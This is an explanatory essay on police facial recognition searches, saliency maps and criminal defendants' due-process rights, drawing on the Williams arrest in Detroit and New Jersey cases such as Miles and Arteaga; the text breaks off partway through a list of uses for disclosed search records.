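# Saliency maps and due process for facial recognition evidence

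## How a face search leads to an arrest, and what a saliency map adds

Facial recognition is software that compares faces in photographs and video. Police use it mainly to identify strangers. They search a database of known faces for matches to a person caught on camera, then investigate one of the people the search returns. The component that compares the faces, called the matcher, is usually a neural network, and even its developers cannot explain in ordinary terms why it scores two faces as alike. Sometimes the search leads police to an innocent person, who then needs a way to contest the identification. The most common technical answer is the saliency map, a picture of a face with coloring over the regions that, in theory, most influenced the matcher's score. How much the map helps depends partly on where in the search the mistake occurred, and it can occur at many points.

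The arrest of Robert Williams shows most of them. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Williams, a Black man from the suburb of Farmington Hills, for a watch theft that someone else had committed. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers represented him, lists his arrest as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face match. Williams sued, and the people who had run the search had to explain it under oath, so outsiders can follow it almost step by step.

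### From a still image to a ranked list

Face recognition does two jobs. One-to-one verification checks a claimed identity, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored face before unlocking. One-to-many identification compares an unknown face with every face in a database and ranks the results. Police looking for a suspect typically use one-to-many searches, as the biometrics researcher Michael King explains in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), which he wrote for Williams's side. Each comparison is a chance for a false match, and a police search can make tens of millions of them, compared with one when a stranger tries to unlock a phone.

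The Detroit search began with a theft on October 2, 2018, when a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola store. Five months later, Detroit police sent three stills from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, where an image examiner, Jennifer Coulson, picked one as the probe image, the picture submitted to the search. In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), Coulson testified that she cropped other people out of the still and changed nothing else. Her manager, Krystal Howard, said in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023) that she had sometimes mirrored the visible half of a face to supply the missing half. Examiners learned in training to run the original photo first, but no rule limited when they could make such edits.

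The probe image was poor even without edits. King estimated that the face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the centers of the eyes. Vendors had told him that false matches become significantly more likely when that distance is below 35 pixels. The best matchers reach accuracy as high as 99.99 percent in government tests, but only under ideal conditions and with a database of mugshots. King knew of no large evaluation on faces this small.

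The software next finds the face, resizes it and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that describes the face. King calls the embedding a template. Training adjusts the matcher to produce similar lists for two photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. It does not require any particular number to represent the width of the nose or the position of the eyes.

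The database of known faces is the gallery. Michigan's held about 49 million images, among them current and expired driver's license photos, arrest photos and some prison photos. The system computes their embeddings in advance, so a new search has to process only the probe. (Michigan's examiners use "gallery" for the list that comes back, which makes their testimony confusing to read.)

For each gallery image the matcher then computes a similarity score, a measure of how close the two embeddings are. A standard choice is cosine similarity, which Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) use in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*. For embeddings a and b it is

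(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Vendors use their own scales, and Michigan's system displayed scores out of 1,000. A score of 990 on that scale does not mean a 99 percent chance that the two faces belong to one person. King is firm on this: a score has no direct tie to statistical confidence, and no universal score counts as a match across different matchers.

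The system reports a match, or includes a candidate, only when the score reaches a set threshold. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that reach the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that fall below it. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so a buyer can learn very little from one without the other. An average rate can also hide large differences between demographic groups. King cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, and his own research found higher false match rates for African Americans than for white people.

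Michigan had set no minimum score. Its system ran two matchers, one from Rank One Computing and an older one from NEC. Howard testified that each returned either 243 faces or none, however weak the 243rd match was. A ranked set of faces like this is called a candidate list. The Shinola probe produced two full lists, 486 images in all. A separate FBI system, which returns 50 faces or none, returned none.

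### What a large gallery does to the odds

An invented example shows why the size of the gallery matters. Suppose a matcher has a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, and police search a gallery of ten million faces that does not include the culprit. The expected number of false matches above the threshold is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99 percent. If the gallery also contains one photo of the culprit and the matcher finds it, police get about eleven names, and all but one belong to innocent people. A stricter threshold, with a false match rate of one in a billion, would cut the expected number of false matches to 0.01, but it would also miss true matches. The loss is worst for poor probes, because low resolution lowers the scores of true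 pairs toward those of false ones.

A fixed-length list removes even this protection. A system that always returns 243 faces will do so even when the culprit is not in the database, and all 243 will be wrong. King quotes NIST's description of such systems as having a false positive identification rate of 100 percent for people missing from the database.

As the gallery grows, the closest wrong face also becomes more similar to the probe. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues searched for the closest wrong face to each of eight people in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots. The average cosine similarity of that face to the probe rose from 0.181 to 0.249 to 0.406. With only eight probes, these figures are rough, but earlier work on gallery size shows the same trend. An innocent person near the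 top of a very large search is there because they resemble the probe. An explanation of the score may well highlight that resemblance, which makes a false match harder to expose by inspecting it.

### From the list to the arrest

Coulson then compared the probe with the returned photos herself, feature by feature, a method examiners call morphological comparison. With a weak probe she typically worked through about 150 faces, though she could not recall how many she had examined that day. She chose the photo that Rank One's matcher had ranked ninth, which came from Williams's expired driver's license.

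The same results also contained reasons for doubt. Eight images had scored higher than that one. Williams's current license photo was in the gallery too, but neither matcher had returned it. NEC's list did not include him, and when a lawyer asked Coulson what she had done with that information, she answered, "Nothing." She also didn't look at the scores, which Howard said examiners learn to ignore. Research that Argueta and colleagues cite suggests that when a top candidate's other photos rank low, the person in the probe may not be in the gallery. By that reasoning, the absence of Williams's current license photo from the results was evidence in his favor.

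In her deposition, Coulson gave a long list of features she had liked in the comparison, including the tip of the nose, the thickness of the lips, the growth of the facial hair and the position of the tips of the ears. But according to King, at the time of the search Coulson had rated the probe "poor" and recorded the ears, hairline, eyebrows, jawline and overall shape of the head as obstructed or not visible. She testified almost four years after the search, which may explain the conflict over the ears but does not make her list more persuasive.

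A second reviewer received only Coulson's lead report, without the candidate lists or her notes on the features, and approved it four minutes after it was sent. The report then went to Detroit with a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification and not probable cause, the standard police must meet for an arrest. Williams's lawyers add, in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), that the report left out the similarity score and the other candidates.

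On July 30, 2019, a detective showed a lineup of Williams's photo and five others to a security contractor for Shinola, who picked Williams. She had never seen the thief in person and had watched the same video as the police. The complaint alleges that an officer had already told her about a face recognition match, and that she held a still from the video beside the photos while she chose. Argueta and colleagues describe the lineup photo as outdated, but according to the complaint it was Williams's current license photo, and his lawyers had the police file. Lineup experiments by Argueta and colleagues suggest that strong lookalikes also mislead witnesses who did see the culprit in person.

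The detective's warrant request reported a facial recognition "hit" and the contractor's choice. According to the lawyers, it left out that the contractor was not an eyewitness, that the probe image was dark and blurry, and that the matching photo came from an expired license. A magistrate approved the warrant in August. Police arrested Williams outside his home on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. On January 13 the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, and the charges were dropped soon afterward.

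Clare Garvie, a researcher on police use of the technology, wrote in an affidavit for another case that a single search involves several decisions by machines and people, each of which can introduce error. In the search that led to Williams's arrest, the matcher placed an old photo ninth on a list with no minimum score. People chose the still, configured the list, picked the ninth face, approved it, built the lineup and wrote the warrant request.

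### The map and the right

A saliency map is an image in which each pixel's value represents the importance of the corresponding pixel in the original picture. It is usually displayed as a heat map over the face. To make one, software may cover parts of the face and record how the score changes, or trace the score back through the network. The map is a post-hoc explanation, computed afterwards for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. According to Lu and colleagues, a map for face recognition should show the regions the model treats as similar when the system declares a match, the regions it treats as dissimilar when the system declares a non-match, and, in a one-to-many search, the regions that each top-ranked gallery face shares with the probe. They show maps for the top five faces, but the number is adjustable and could extend to a ninth. Each map concerns one score between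 two images and does not include a false match rate, the other candidates or a record of what the examiner did. In Williams's case, it would also have covered a face so small that, based on King's estimate of the matcher's input size, software had to interpolate more than half of the pixels.

Due process is the US Constitution's guarantee that the government will not take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. Four parts of it matter to a defendant whom a face search helped to accuse. The first is notice that police used a face search. The second is access to favorable material the government holds, which American lawyers call Brady material after a 1963 Supreme Court decision. The third is a real chance to test the evidence, for instance by having an expert examine it or by questioning the people who produced it. The fourth is that the court must have a reliable basis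 for admitting the identification if prosecutors want to put it before a jury.

Williams received some of this information late and never received the rest. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* described him as a rare case of someone who discovered that a face match had led to his arrest. According to Howard's deposition, when a search produced no lead, or a lead to someone whom police never arrested, the state police did nothing to get that information to the defense lawyer of the person eventually charged. The case against Williams ended before trial, so no jury heard about the match and no judge had to rule on its reliability. A settlement in June 2024 changed the rules in Detroit. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, examiners there must now give detectives, courts and attorneys key information about a search, including the factors that make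 it less reliable, and police may not hold a lineup based on a face recognition lead alone.

None of those terms, as summarized, mentions a saliency map. Suppose Williams's lawyers had received one, a heat map of the ninth-ranked photo beside the blurry still. Would it have given them notice, access to favorable material, or a chance to test the match, or given the court the reliable basis it needed?

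## The view that a match is only a lead and needs no explanation

Some prosecutors and police chiefs would say that Williams's lawyers didn't need a saliency map, because a face match is not evidence. They would say it gives police a name, police then look for evidence against that person, and a court should judge the case on what they find. Prosecutors in Hudson County, New Jersey, made this argument in *State v. Miles*, a murder case in which a trial judge had ordered them to hand over technical details of a face search. They appealed as far as the state supreme court, where the state's attorney general and its association of police chiefs supported them.

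### The prosecutors' case

Someone shot and killed Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City on June 5, 2021. *Letter in Lieu of Brief on Behalf of the State*, by assistant prosecutor Signorelli (2025), describes the investigation. A confidential informant watched video from the scene and recognized a man known as "Fat Daddy". The informant also gave police the man's Instagram handle, his girlfriend's handle, the couple's address and a description of her car. Officers ran a face search on a photo from the man's Instagram account, which led them to Tybear Miles. The informant then confirmed from a mugshot that Miles was Fat Daddy. Three days later, Miles's sister, his ex-girlfriend and a man who had frequented the area for about twenty years each identified him in surveillance video or stills from it. Police charged him the next day.

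The probe image came from Instagram, not the crime video. Police already suspected the account's owner, and they learned his legal name from the search. Naming a suspect from his Instagram photo is much easier than identifying a stranger from a blurry still.

Signorelli argues that New Jersey's discovery rules, though broad, cover only relevant material, and that nothing about this search is relevant. The informant's tip came before the search and would have led police to the same witnesses without it. Those witnesses knew Miles, and police showed them nothing the software produced. The State will not mention the search at trial, so the jury will not have to evaluate a match.

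In her second brief, *Letter in Lieu of Brief on Behalf of the State*, Signorelli (2026) accuses the outside groups that supported Miles of conflating the duty to disclose material to the defense with the duty to prove that a technology is reliable before a jury hears its results. She says the police chiefs made the same complaint. In two earlier New Jersey disputes over secret software, prosecutors had planned to call experts who relied on the software, whereas no expert will rely on it against Miles. She also cites a Minnesota judge who excluded a face match from evidence in 2024 but still thought the technology valuable for investigations, and who refused to dismiss the charges because there was a separate identification.

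Signorelli still accepts that the State should disclose the police report that mentions the search, the probe image and the candidate list, just as it would disclose the filler photos in a lineup, and she writes that it did. Defense lawyers can use the list to ask officers why they pursued Miles and ignored everyone else on it. But she resists disclosure of how the software works, and points out that Miles had offered no expert to explain why he needed that. She finds some support in the brief that King, the expert in the Williams case, filed in *Miles*. King conceded that source code and a list of facial measurements would not be particularly useful, because people cannot readily interpret the networks inside a modern matcher.

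The argument is strong on these facts. A sister can recognize her brother in clear video without matching software. If a saliency map showed that the software had relied mostly on Miles's hairline, that might weaken the link between the Instagram photo and the mugshot, but the evidence from the informant and the three other witnesses would remain.

The argument has weaknesses, though. The psychologist Gary Wells argued in his brief that if the search had produced a different name, police would probably never have interviewed those witnesses. Signorelli replies that the address and the Instagram handles would have led police to Miles without the search. She may well be right, but this is a guess about an investigation that never took place. The sister and the ex-girlfriend identified Miles in stills taken at a grocery store earlier that evening, which places him in the area but not at the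 shooting. Signorelli's first brief also calls the search result a "positive match", although the argument depends on its being only a lead.

Signorelli herself also limits the State's position by distinguishing *Miles* from *United States v. Delisfort*, a 2025 military case that was dismissed, with prosecutors free to bring it again. The government there had no identification apart from the face search and had never given the defense the other candidates. The view therefore applies only when there is other evidence that is independent of the search.

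### What the judge who signs the warrant knows

A match can affect a case even if the jury never hears about it. Long before trial, police may use it to persuade a judge to approve a search or an arrest, and the suspect is not there to object.

*State v. Tolbert*, a murder case in Cleveland, centers on a dispute over such a warrant. Judge Calabrese (2025) recounts the facts for Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals. On February 14, 2024, street cameras recorded a man shooting another man twice from behind. The gunman appeared near 403 East 152nd Street before the shooting and ran back toward it afterward. On February 20, detectives watching a live camera saw a man leave the area of that building and go to a store. His build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the gunman's. The detectives sent stills from the store's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which runs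 searches for police using Clearview AI's software. The center returned the name Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives learned that his parole address was Apartment 1 at 403 East 152nd Street.

The center's report carried a disclaimer in bold type that police were to treat the results as leads, verify any identification independently, and keep the results out of court filings. Detective Michael Legg applied for a search warrant the same day. In his sworn affidavit, he wrote that police had "received an identification" through the Fusion Center, but he did not mention face recognition. A judge signed the warrant, and officers searched the apartment and found a 9 mm pistol that police believe was the murder weapon, according to Government Technology.

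Tolbert asked the trial court to throw out the evidence. At the hearing on January 9, 2025, prosecutors said they did not intend to use face recognition at trial, so the court considered only the warrant and held no hearing on whether the technology was reliable. Judge Richard McMonagle suppressed everything police had found. He compared the affidavit to one that relies on an anonymous informant, and said a judge who had known the information was "admittedly unreliable" would have seen a red flag.

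The appeals court reversed him on September 25, 2025, because he had skipped the steps the US Supreme Court set out in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). Under *Franks*, a trial judge first decides whether the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. An omission counts if the officer meant it to mislead or was reckless about whether it would. The judge then strikes out the false material and decides whether the rest of the affidavit still establishes probable cause. The warrant is void only if it does not. Calabrese pointed out that McMonagle had made neither finding. McMonagle also had not ruled on a separate Ohio test, which limits how far an officer may present an inference as a fact. Tolbert had complained that a "likely match" became an "identification". The appeals court sent all of this back to McMonagle and did not rule on whether a face match can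 supply probable cause.

The State was appealing again by April 2026. Kessler, Gilbert and Levenson (2026) defend a suppression order in *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union*, filed for the ACLU and other groups, so the trial court had evidently ruled for Tolbert a second time. They accuse the detective of scrubbing mention of facial recognition from his affidavit and quote testimony that the search had returned "multiple photos of multiple people". No decision in that appeal had surfaced by early December 2026.

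The second *Franks* step is probably the harder one. Without the match, the affidavit still states that the gunman ran toward 403 East 152nd Street and that a man who looked like him used its front entrance six days later, which is a fair argument for the State. But Tolbert's lawyers say that video from the night of the killing shows the man entering and leaving a different building, number 363. In the passages the appeals court quotes, the link between the suspect and Apartment 1 in particular is the parole record, which police found through the match. The match could therefore determine whether the jury hears about the gun, even if it is never presented at trial.

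A saliency map would do little at either step. The judge who signed the warrant lacked much simpler facts, namely that a computer search had produced several candidates and that the office running it had called the result a lead.

Other police departments have faced similar accusations. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes a woman who spent six months in jail. It alleges that Maryland police hid their reliance on a false match from the court that issued the warrant. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, is suing over his arrest for a crime in a city he had never visited. According to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police used a false match to get the warrant and concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime. Both accounts come from the complainants' side.

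### An arrest with no corroboration, and one with a lineup

In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed a lawsuit over an arrest based on a match alone to proceed. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law.

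Meredith was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to take Osorio's allegations as true. Nobody has proved them yet, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), reports that the software matched the bank's image both to an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to the Facebook profile of another man who looked quite different from him. The complaint gives no reason for Kilmer's choice of Osorio. If that is what happened, a heat map for each candidate might have given the detective something to examine, but he could have learned more by asking where Osorio had been that day.

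The Florence department's own policy already treated a match as only a lead. The ruling holds police to the rule they say they follow, and in that sense it is consistent with the prosecutors' position in *Miles*. It also counts the detective's silence against him. Meredith saw good reason to think that no one would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had given "a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio.

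Porcha Woodruff, by contrast, lost her lawsuit in August 2025. Detroit police had arrested her for a carjacking after a face search, although she was eight months pregnant and the victim had mentioned no pregnancy. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and Woodruff sued the detective. The court ruled against her but still wrote, in a passage quoted by Kessler and colleagues, that today's searches "may be fundamentally unreliable" because of flaws in the software and mistakes by the people who run it.

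Police had more against Woodruff than a match, because the victim had chosen her from a photo lineup. Argueta and colleagues report that the lineup used an old driver's license photo although a newer one existed. They also name nine people whom police wrongly arrested after a face search and a witness's mistaken choice from a lineup. Kessler and colleagues report at least 14 known wrongful arrests from false matches. So in many of the known failures, police had some corroboration that was also wrong.

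### How a lead can spoil a lineup

The lineup experiment that Argueta and colleagues ran at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana suggests why. The search picks out a suspect for looking like the culprit, and the witness then looks for the same resemblance. If the software has wrongly matched an innocent person, the witness is more likely than usual to choose that person too. Police usually treat the witness's choice as a second, separate piece of evidence despite this overlap.

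The researchers had used ArcFace, a standard open matcher, to search their galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots for the closest lookalike of each of eight men. Those eight men were the culprits in the lineups. All the photos showed Black men, partly because that group had the most usable images. Each lineup had six photos, five of which were fillers, people known to be innocent. The fillers stayed the same for a given culprit. The sixth photo showed either the culprit or his lookalike from one of the three galleries.

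The witnesses were 104 students. To learn a culprit's face, each student studied one photo of him, then sorted eight more, four of him and four of other men, until they had separated them correctly. After a minute's break, they saw six lineup photos one at a time in random order, answered yes or no to whether each showed the culprit, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Every student did this for six culprits. In one phase of the experiment, the lineups included the culprit and lookalikes from the two smaller galleries. In the other, they included only lookalikes, drawn from all three galleries.

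| Sixth photo in the lineup | Chose that photo | Chose a filler | Chose nobody | Mean confidence when choosing anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.46 |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.80 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.44 |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.18 |

The figures in the second column matter most because police know a witness who picks a filler is mistaken, while a witness who picks the lookalike seems to confirm the match. Witnesses picked the lookalike in about one lineup in twelve with the smaller galleries and one in five with the largest.

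Students picked the culprit between six and seven times as often as they picked an innocent lookalike for the two smaller galleries, but less than three times as often for the largest. The same choice by the same kind of witness is therefore much weaker evidence of guilt when the suspect came from a bigger search, and police could not detect the difference from the witness's answer.

The confidence result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Students who chose someone were significantly more confident with lookalikes from the 24,000-image gallery than with those from the 5,000-image gallery, but not significantly more confident than with those from the 500-image gallery. These averages also include students who chose a filler, about two-thirds of those who chose anyone in the largest-gallery lineups, so they don't show that students who picked the lookalike were especially sure. Students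 were most confident when the culprit was in the lineup, so confidence still carried some information.

There are other reasons for caution. Errors barely changed as the gallery grew from 500 to 5,000 images and then jumped, and the jump rests on 104 lineups built around six culprits. The largest gallery came from a later release of the photo collection and appeared in only one phase. Each student contributed several answers, but the main tests treat them as separate observations. Studying photos at a table is also very different from seeing a robbery. And the experiment always used the software's top result, whereas in a police search an examiner usually chooses from a list of candidates.

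Still, the direction of the effect makes sense. Police galleries are far larger than 24,000 images, and Argueta and colleagues expect the problem to be worse at that scale. They have not tested this, but lookalikes drawn from millions of faces would probably be at least as convincing as those drawn from 24,000 images.

None of this undermines the sister's identification in *Miles*, because she knew the man and police showed her stills from the video instead of a lineup of similar-looking strangers. Signorelli is right that research on identifying strangers applies little to her, but it is quite relevant to Woodruff's case and to Williams's, where the person choosing from the lineup had only watched the same video as the police.

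### Rules that require more than a match

Lawmakers and courts have started to write the lead-only principle into binding rules, but they differ on how independent the other evidence must be.

Indiana's law, which took effect in 2026, applies early in the investigation. If police used face recognition to identify a suspect, they may not hold a lineup unless they have "other evidence, in addition to the use of facial recognition technology", that the suspect committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues, who quote the law, think it might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. It stops police from using a lineup to manufacture the first support for a match, which is the practice their experiment measured. It also fits the American Psychological Association's advice that police should have evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone before showing that person to a witness. The settlement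 in Williams's case imposes much the same limit on lineups in Detroit.

Under Maryland's 2024 statute, a match may not be the sole basis for probable cause, and police need additional evidence that they obtained independently. If a court counts a lineup built around the match as independent evidence, the statute will still allow cases like Woodruff's. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

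Rules of this kind reduce the need for an explanation. If police check a lead against a phone record, a fingerprint or a solid alibi, they will usually discover a false match, and it hardly matters which part of the face raised the score. But it is hard for a defendant to find out whether police made such a check. A lineup choice looks the same in a police report whether it came before the search or because of it. To tell the two apart, the defense needs to know when police ran the search, which faces it returned, and what officers had shown or told each witness by then.

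## The view that the defence needs the records of the search

Public defenders and civil liberties groups think police should always give the defense information about a face recognition search, even if prosecutors don't plan to mention the search at trial. In *Brief of Amici Curiae the American Civil Liberties Union*, filed in *Miles*, Nandagopalan, Reisman and colleagues asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to require this whenever police use face recognition to settle on a suspect. They don't want prosecutors to decide case by case, because a prosecutor knows little about the defense's plans and may share the tunnel vision that led to the charge.

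Lerer (2025), in *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae*, compares the software to an informant. If an informant had given police Miles's name, the State would have to tell the defense why it considered him reliable, whether he was biased against Miles and what police had promised him, even if other witnesses later identified Miles. Lerer, who wrote for the state's public defenders, sees no reason to require less when the name comes from software. The comparison works well for a matcher's error rates, which are much like an informant's track record, but less well for its source code, since nobody can inspect an informant's mind. Lawyers instead ask the informant why he thought the man was Miles. A saliency map is one attempt at a substitute for that questioning, which isn't possible with a matcher.

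Nandagopalan and colleagues go further and argue that no later identification is truly independent once police have run a search, because lookalikes can fool even people who know the accused. They cite Steven Talley, whom the FBI arrested for two Denver bank robberies. Two anonymous tipsters, his ex-wife and an FBI facial analysis unit all identified him from the robbery footage, but evidence later emerged that he had alibis for both robberies. This is a useful warning about relying on relatives, but it is one case, and by their account nobody had used face search software, so it doesn't show that Miles's sister was likely to be wrong.

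Their evidence on secrecy is better. They cite a Washington Post investigation of police records from 15 states, which covered more than 1,000 criminal investigations and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about face searches. In one case, an officer applying for a warrant attributed a false match to "a credible source", and police then arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in a state he had never visited.

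### Brady and the open file

*Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 decision behind the term Brady material, sets the constitutional minimum for disclosure. Prosecutors violate due process if they withhold evidence that is favorable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Later decisions extended the duty to impeachment evidence, which discredits a witness or an investigation, and required prosecutors to find out what favorable evidence the police have. A face search can produce a good deal of favorable evidence, such as a stronger candidate whom police ignored, a heavily edited probe or an analyst's note of doubt.

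The difficulty under Brady is that the missing evidence must be "material", which roughly means important enough to undermine confidence in the verdict. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court upheld a drug conviction although the defense had never received the other photos that a face search returned. The court reasoned that Willie Lynch could not show that the people in them resembled him, but he could hardly have shown this without seeing the photos. Goldberg (2021), in *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?*, examines the case as an example of the problems with applying Brady to face searches.

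New Jersey requires prosecutors to disclose more. After an indictment, Rule 3:13-3(b) entitles defendants to relevant material, meaning anything with some tendency to prove or disprove a fact that matters to the case. Lawyers call this an open-file approach. The defendant doesn't have to show that the material would change the verdict, but judges will refuse what they call an "unfocused, haphazard search for evidence". Judges can also order disclosure beyond the rule when fairness requires it.

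Lerer uses this difference to answer the argument that a match is only a lead. In her view, the strength of the State's other evidence affects what a judge should do if records are missing, but not whether the State owed them to the defence.

### *Pickett* and the test for secret software

Companies often treat the workings of their software as trade secrets. New Jersey's test for when the defence may examine them comes from a DNA case, *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors wanted to connect Pickett to a murder using TrueAllele, a program designed by their expert that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. Pickett asked for an independent expert to examine the source code, the instructions written by the programmers, before a judge decided whether the method was reliable, but the trial judge refused.

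The Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, reversed that decision. According to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2021), Judge Douglas Fasciale reasoned that without the code a court would have to accept the company's claims of reliability unconditionally. Criminal Legal News reports that eighteen other courts had refused to allow independent review of TrueAllele's code. The number did not persuade Fasciale, who called those rulings a "house of cards" because later courts had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling without examining it much.

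Under *Pickett*, whoever wants to keep the information from the defense must first show good cause, for instance that it is a trade secret. If they succeed, the burden shifts to the defendant, who must show a particularized need for it. The judge considers four factors:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering a party to try to produce the information, including how far expert testimony supports the request
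2. how specific the request is
3. how the court could protect the company's intellectual property, for example with a protective order that limits who sees it
4. any other relevant factors unique to the case.

A defendant doesn't have to prove that the software made a mistake, which would be nearly impossible before seeing the software. But the first factor makes an expert very valuable, and many defendants will struggle to pay for one.

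### *Arteaga* and the thirteen items

*Pickett* involved an expert who would testify about the software's results. Two years later, in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the same court, the New Jersey Appellate Division, had to decide whether its reasoning also covered a face search that prosecutors did not plan to present at trial. According to Judge Hany Mawla's opinion, a man pistol-whipped an employee at a store in West New York, New Jersey, on November 29, 2019, and escaped with $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the store's video to a state intelligence center, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective captured another still, searched with it and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

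The New York report carried a warning, reproduced in Garvie's *Face Recognition Technology*, that the result was "merely a lead". The employee and the store's manager then each picked Arteaga from a photo lineup. The manager had not been there during the robbery, but she thought she recognized the robber on video as a man who had spoken to her in the store.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items:

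| Subject | Request, with its number on the list |
|---|---|
| Software | Name, manufacturer, version and year (1); error rates and the method behind them (4); results in NIST tests (5) |
| Inner workings | Source code (2); facial measurements the system uses and their weights (3) |
| Photos | Original probe (6); edited copies and a list of the edits (7); the matching database photo, with its score or rank (8) |
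| Results | Explanation of the scores or ranks and their scale (9); candidate list with scores, or its first twenty entries (10) |
| Gallery | Size, sources, upkeep, access and privacy policy (11) |
| Analyst | Report and notes (12); name, training and qualifications (13) |

Most of these are ordinary records with obvious uses for a lawyer. Lerer notes, for example, that New York police have pasted other people's features onto probe photos, which a list of edits would reveal. A lawyer who knew that the gallery held only mugshots from New York and New Jersey could point out that it can't contain a culprit whom police in those states have never arrested.

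The analyst's records matter because people make mistakes too. Lerer borrows a calculation from the National Academies of Sciences. Suppose an analyst wrongly accepts 1 percent of the innocent faces they review. If they look through 50 innocent faces, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.40.

Prosecutors handed over items 8 and 10 and resisted the rest. To support the request, the defense filed a declaration by Derek Riley, a computer scientist at the Milwaukee School of Engineering. Riley wrote that to judge the result's reliability he would need to understand the model, its training data and its performance on images like those in the case. Without that information, he said, nobody could consider the results "scientifically replicable or relevant".

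The trial judge denied the request. She thought the search had produced only a photo that resembled the robber, and that the New York police were outside the prosecutor's control. The Appellate Division reversed her on June 7, 2023, and ordered prosecutors to produce the other eleven items. Judge Mawla explained that if the software returns the wrong man, police will build a lineup without the culprit. He also counted the New York police as part of the prosecution team, because they had run the search at New Jersey's request. The court still allowed the witnesses' identifications into evidence because it found the lineup procedure flawed but acceptable.

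The defense clearly won *Arteaga*, but the win was easier because prosecutors never argued that the source code or anything else on the list was a trade secret. The court therefore granted items 2 and 3, the two most intrusive requests, without hearing the objection a vendor would be most likely to raise.

### What *Miles* requires

Miles's lawyer copied the thirteen items word for word, and the trial judge ordered all of them. The prosecutors' appeal reached the New Jersey Supreme Court, where Fasciale was by then a justice. He wrote the unanimous decision of June 24, 2026, which upheld most of the order.

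Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, describes a weaker case than the prosecutors did. No video showed the shooting, and none of the people who identified Miles said he was the gunman. Someone at the scene had handed police a note saying that the shooter had dreadlocks and the last name Collins. The State had given the defense only four pages about the face search, and they left much unexplained. There seemed to have been two searches, each with ten results. One ranked Miles eighth. The other returned five photos of him in the first five places, followed by photos of five other people. The police report mentioned only a "positive match". Lerer identifies the matcher in the first search as NEC's and the one in the second as Rank One's. Matchers from the same two companies were used to search for the Shinola thief.

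A defense lawyer can use these pages to make an officer explain why police trusted one matcher over the other, and whether anyone looked into the seven higher-ranked results on NEC's list. The pages may also help prosecutors. Five photos of one man in the top five places suggest that the Instagram photo did show Miles, though several photos of a close lookalike might also rank together. Lerer rightly objects that having many photos in the gallery raised Miles's chances of appearing on the list, but this doesn't easily explain why his photos took all five top places.

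The court ordered the State to produce two categories of records. The first covers the tools, including the software's name, maker and version, its error rates, the database and the operator. The second covers how police used them, including the original probe image, any edited copies and the photos the search returned. Fasciale rejected a fixed checklist for every case but wrote that such basic information will usually be "the minimum necessary" for a fair trial.

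He named three ways in which Miles could use the records:

- **Impeaching the identifications.** The informant knew the man in the video only by a nickname. As far as the record shows, police used face recognition to get a mugshot of Miles and nobody else, and then showed it to the informant.
- **Challenging the investigation.** Miles disputes that police would have found his sister and ex-girlfriend without the search. His lawyer could also question officers about how they used the software and what they knew about its accuracy.
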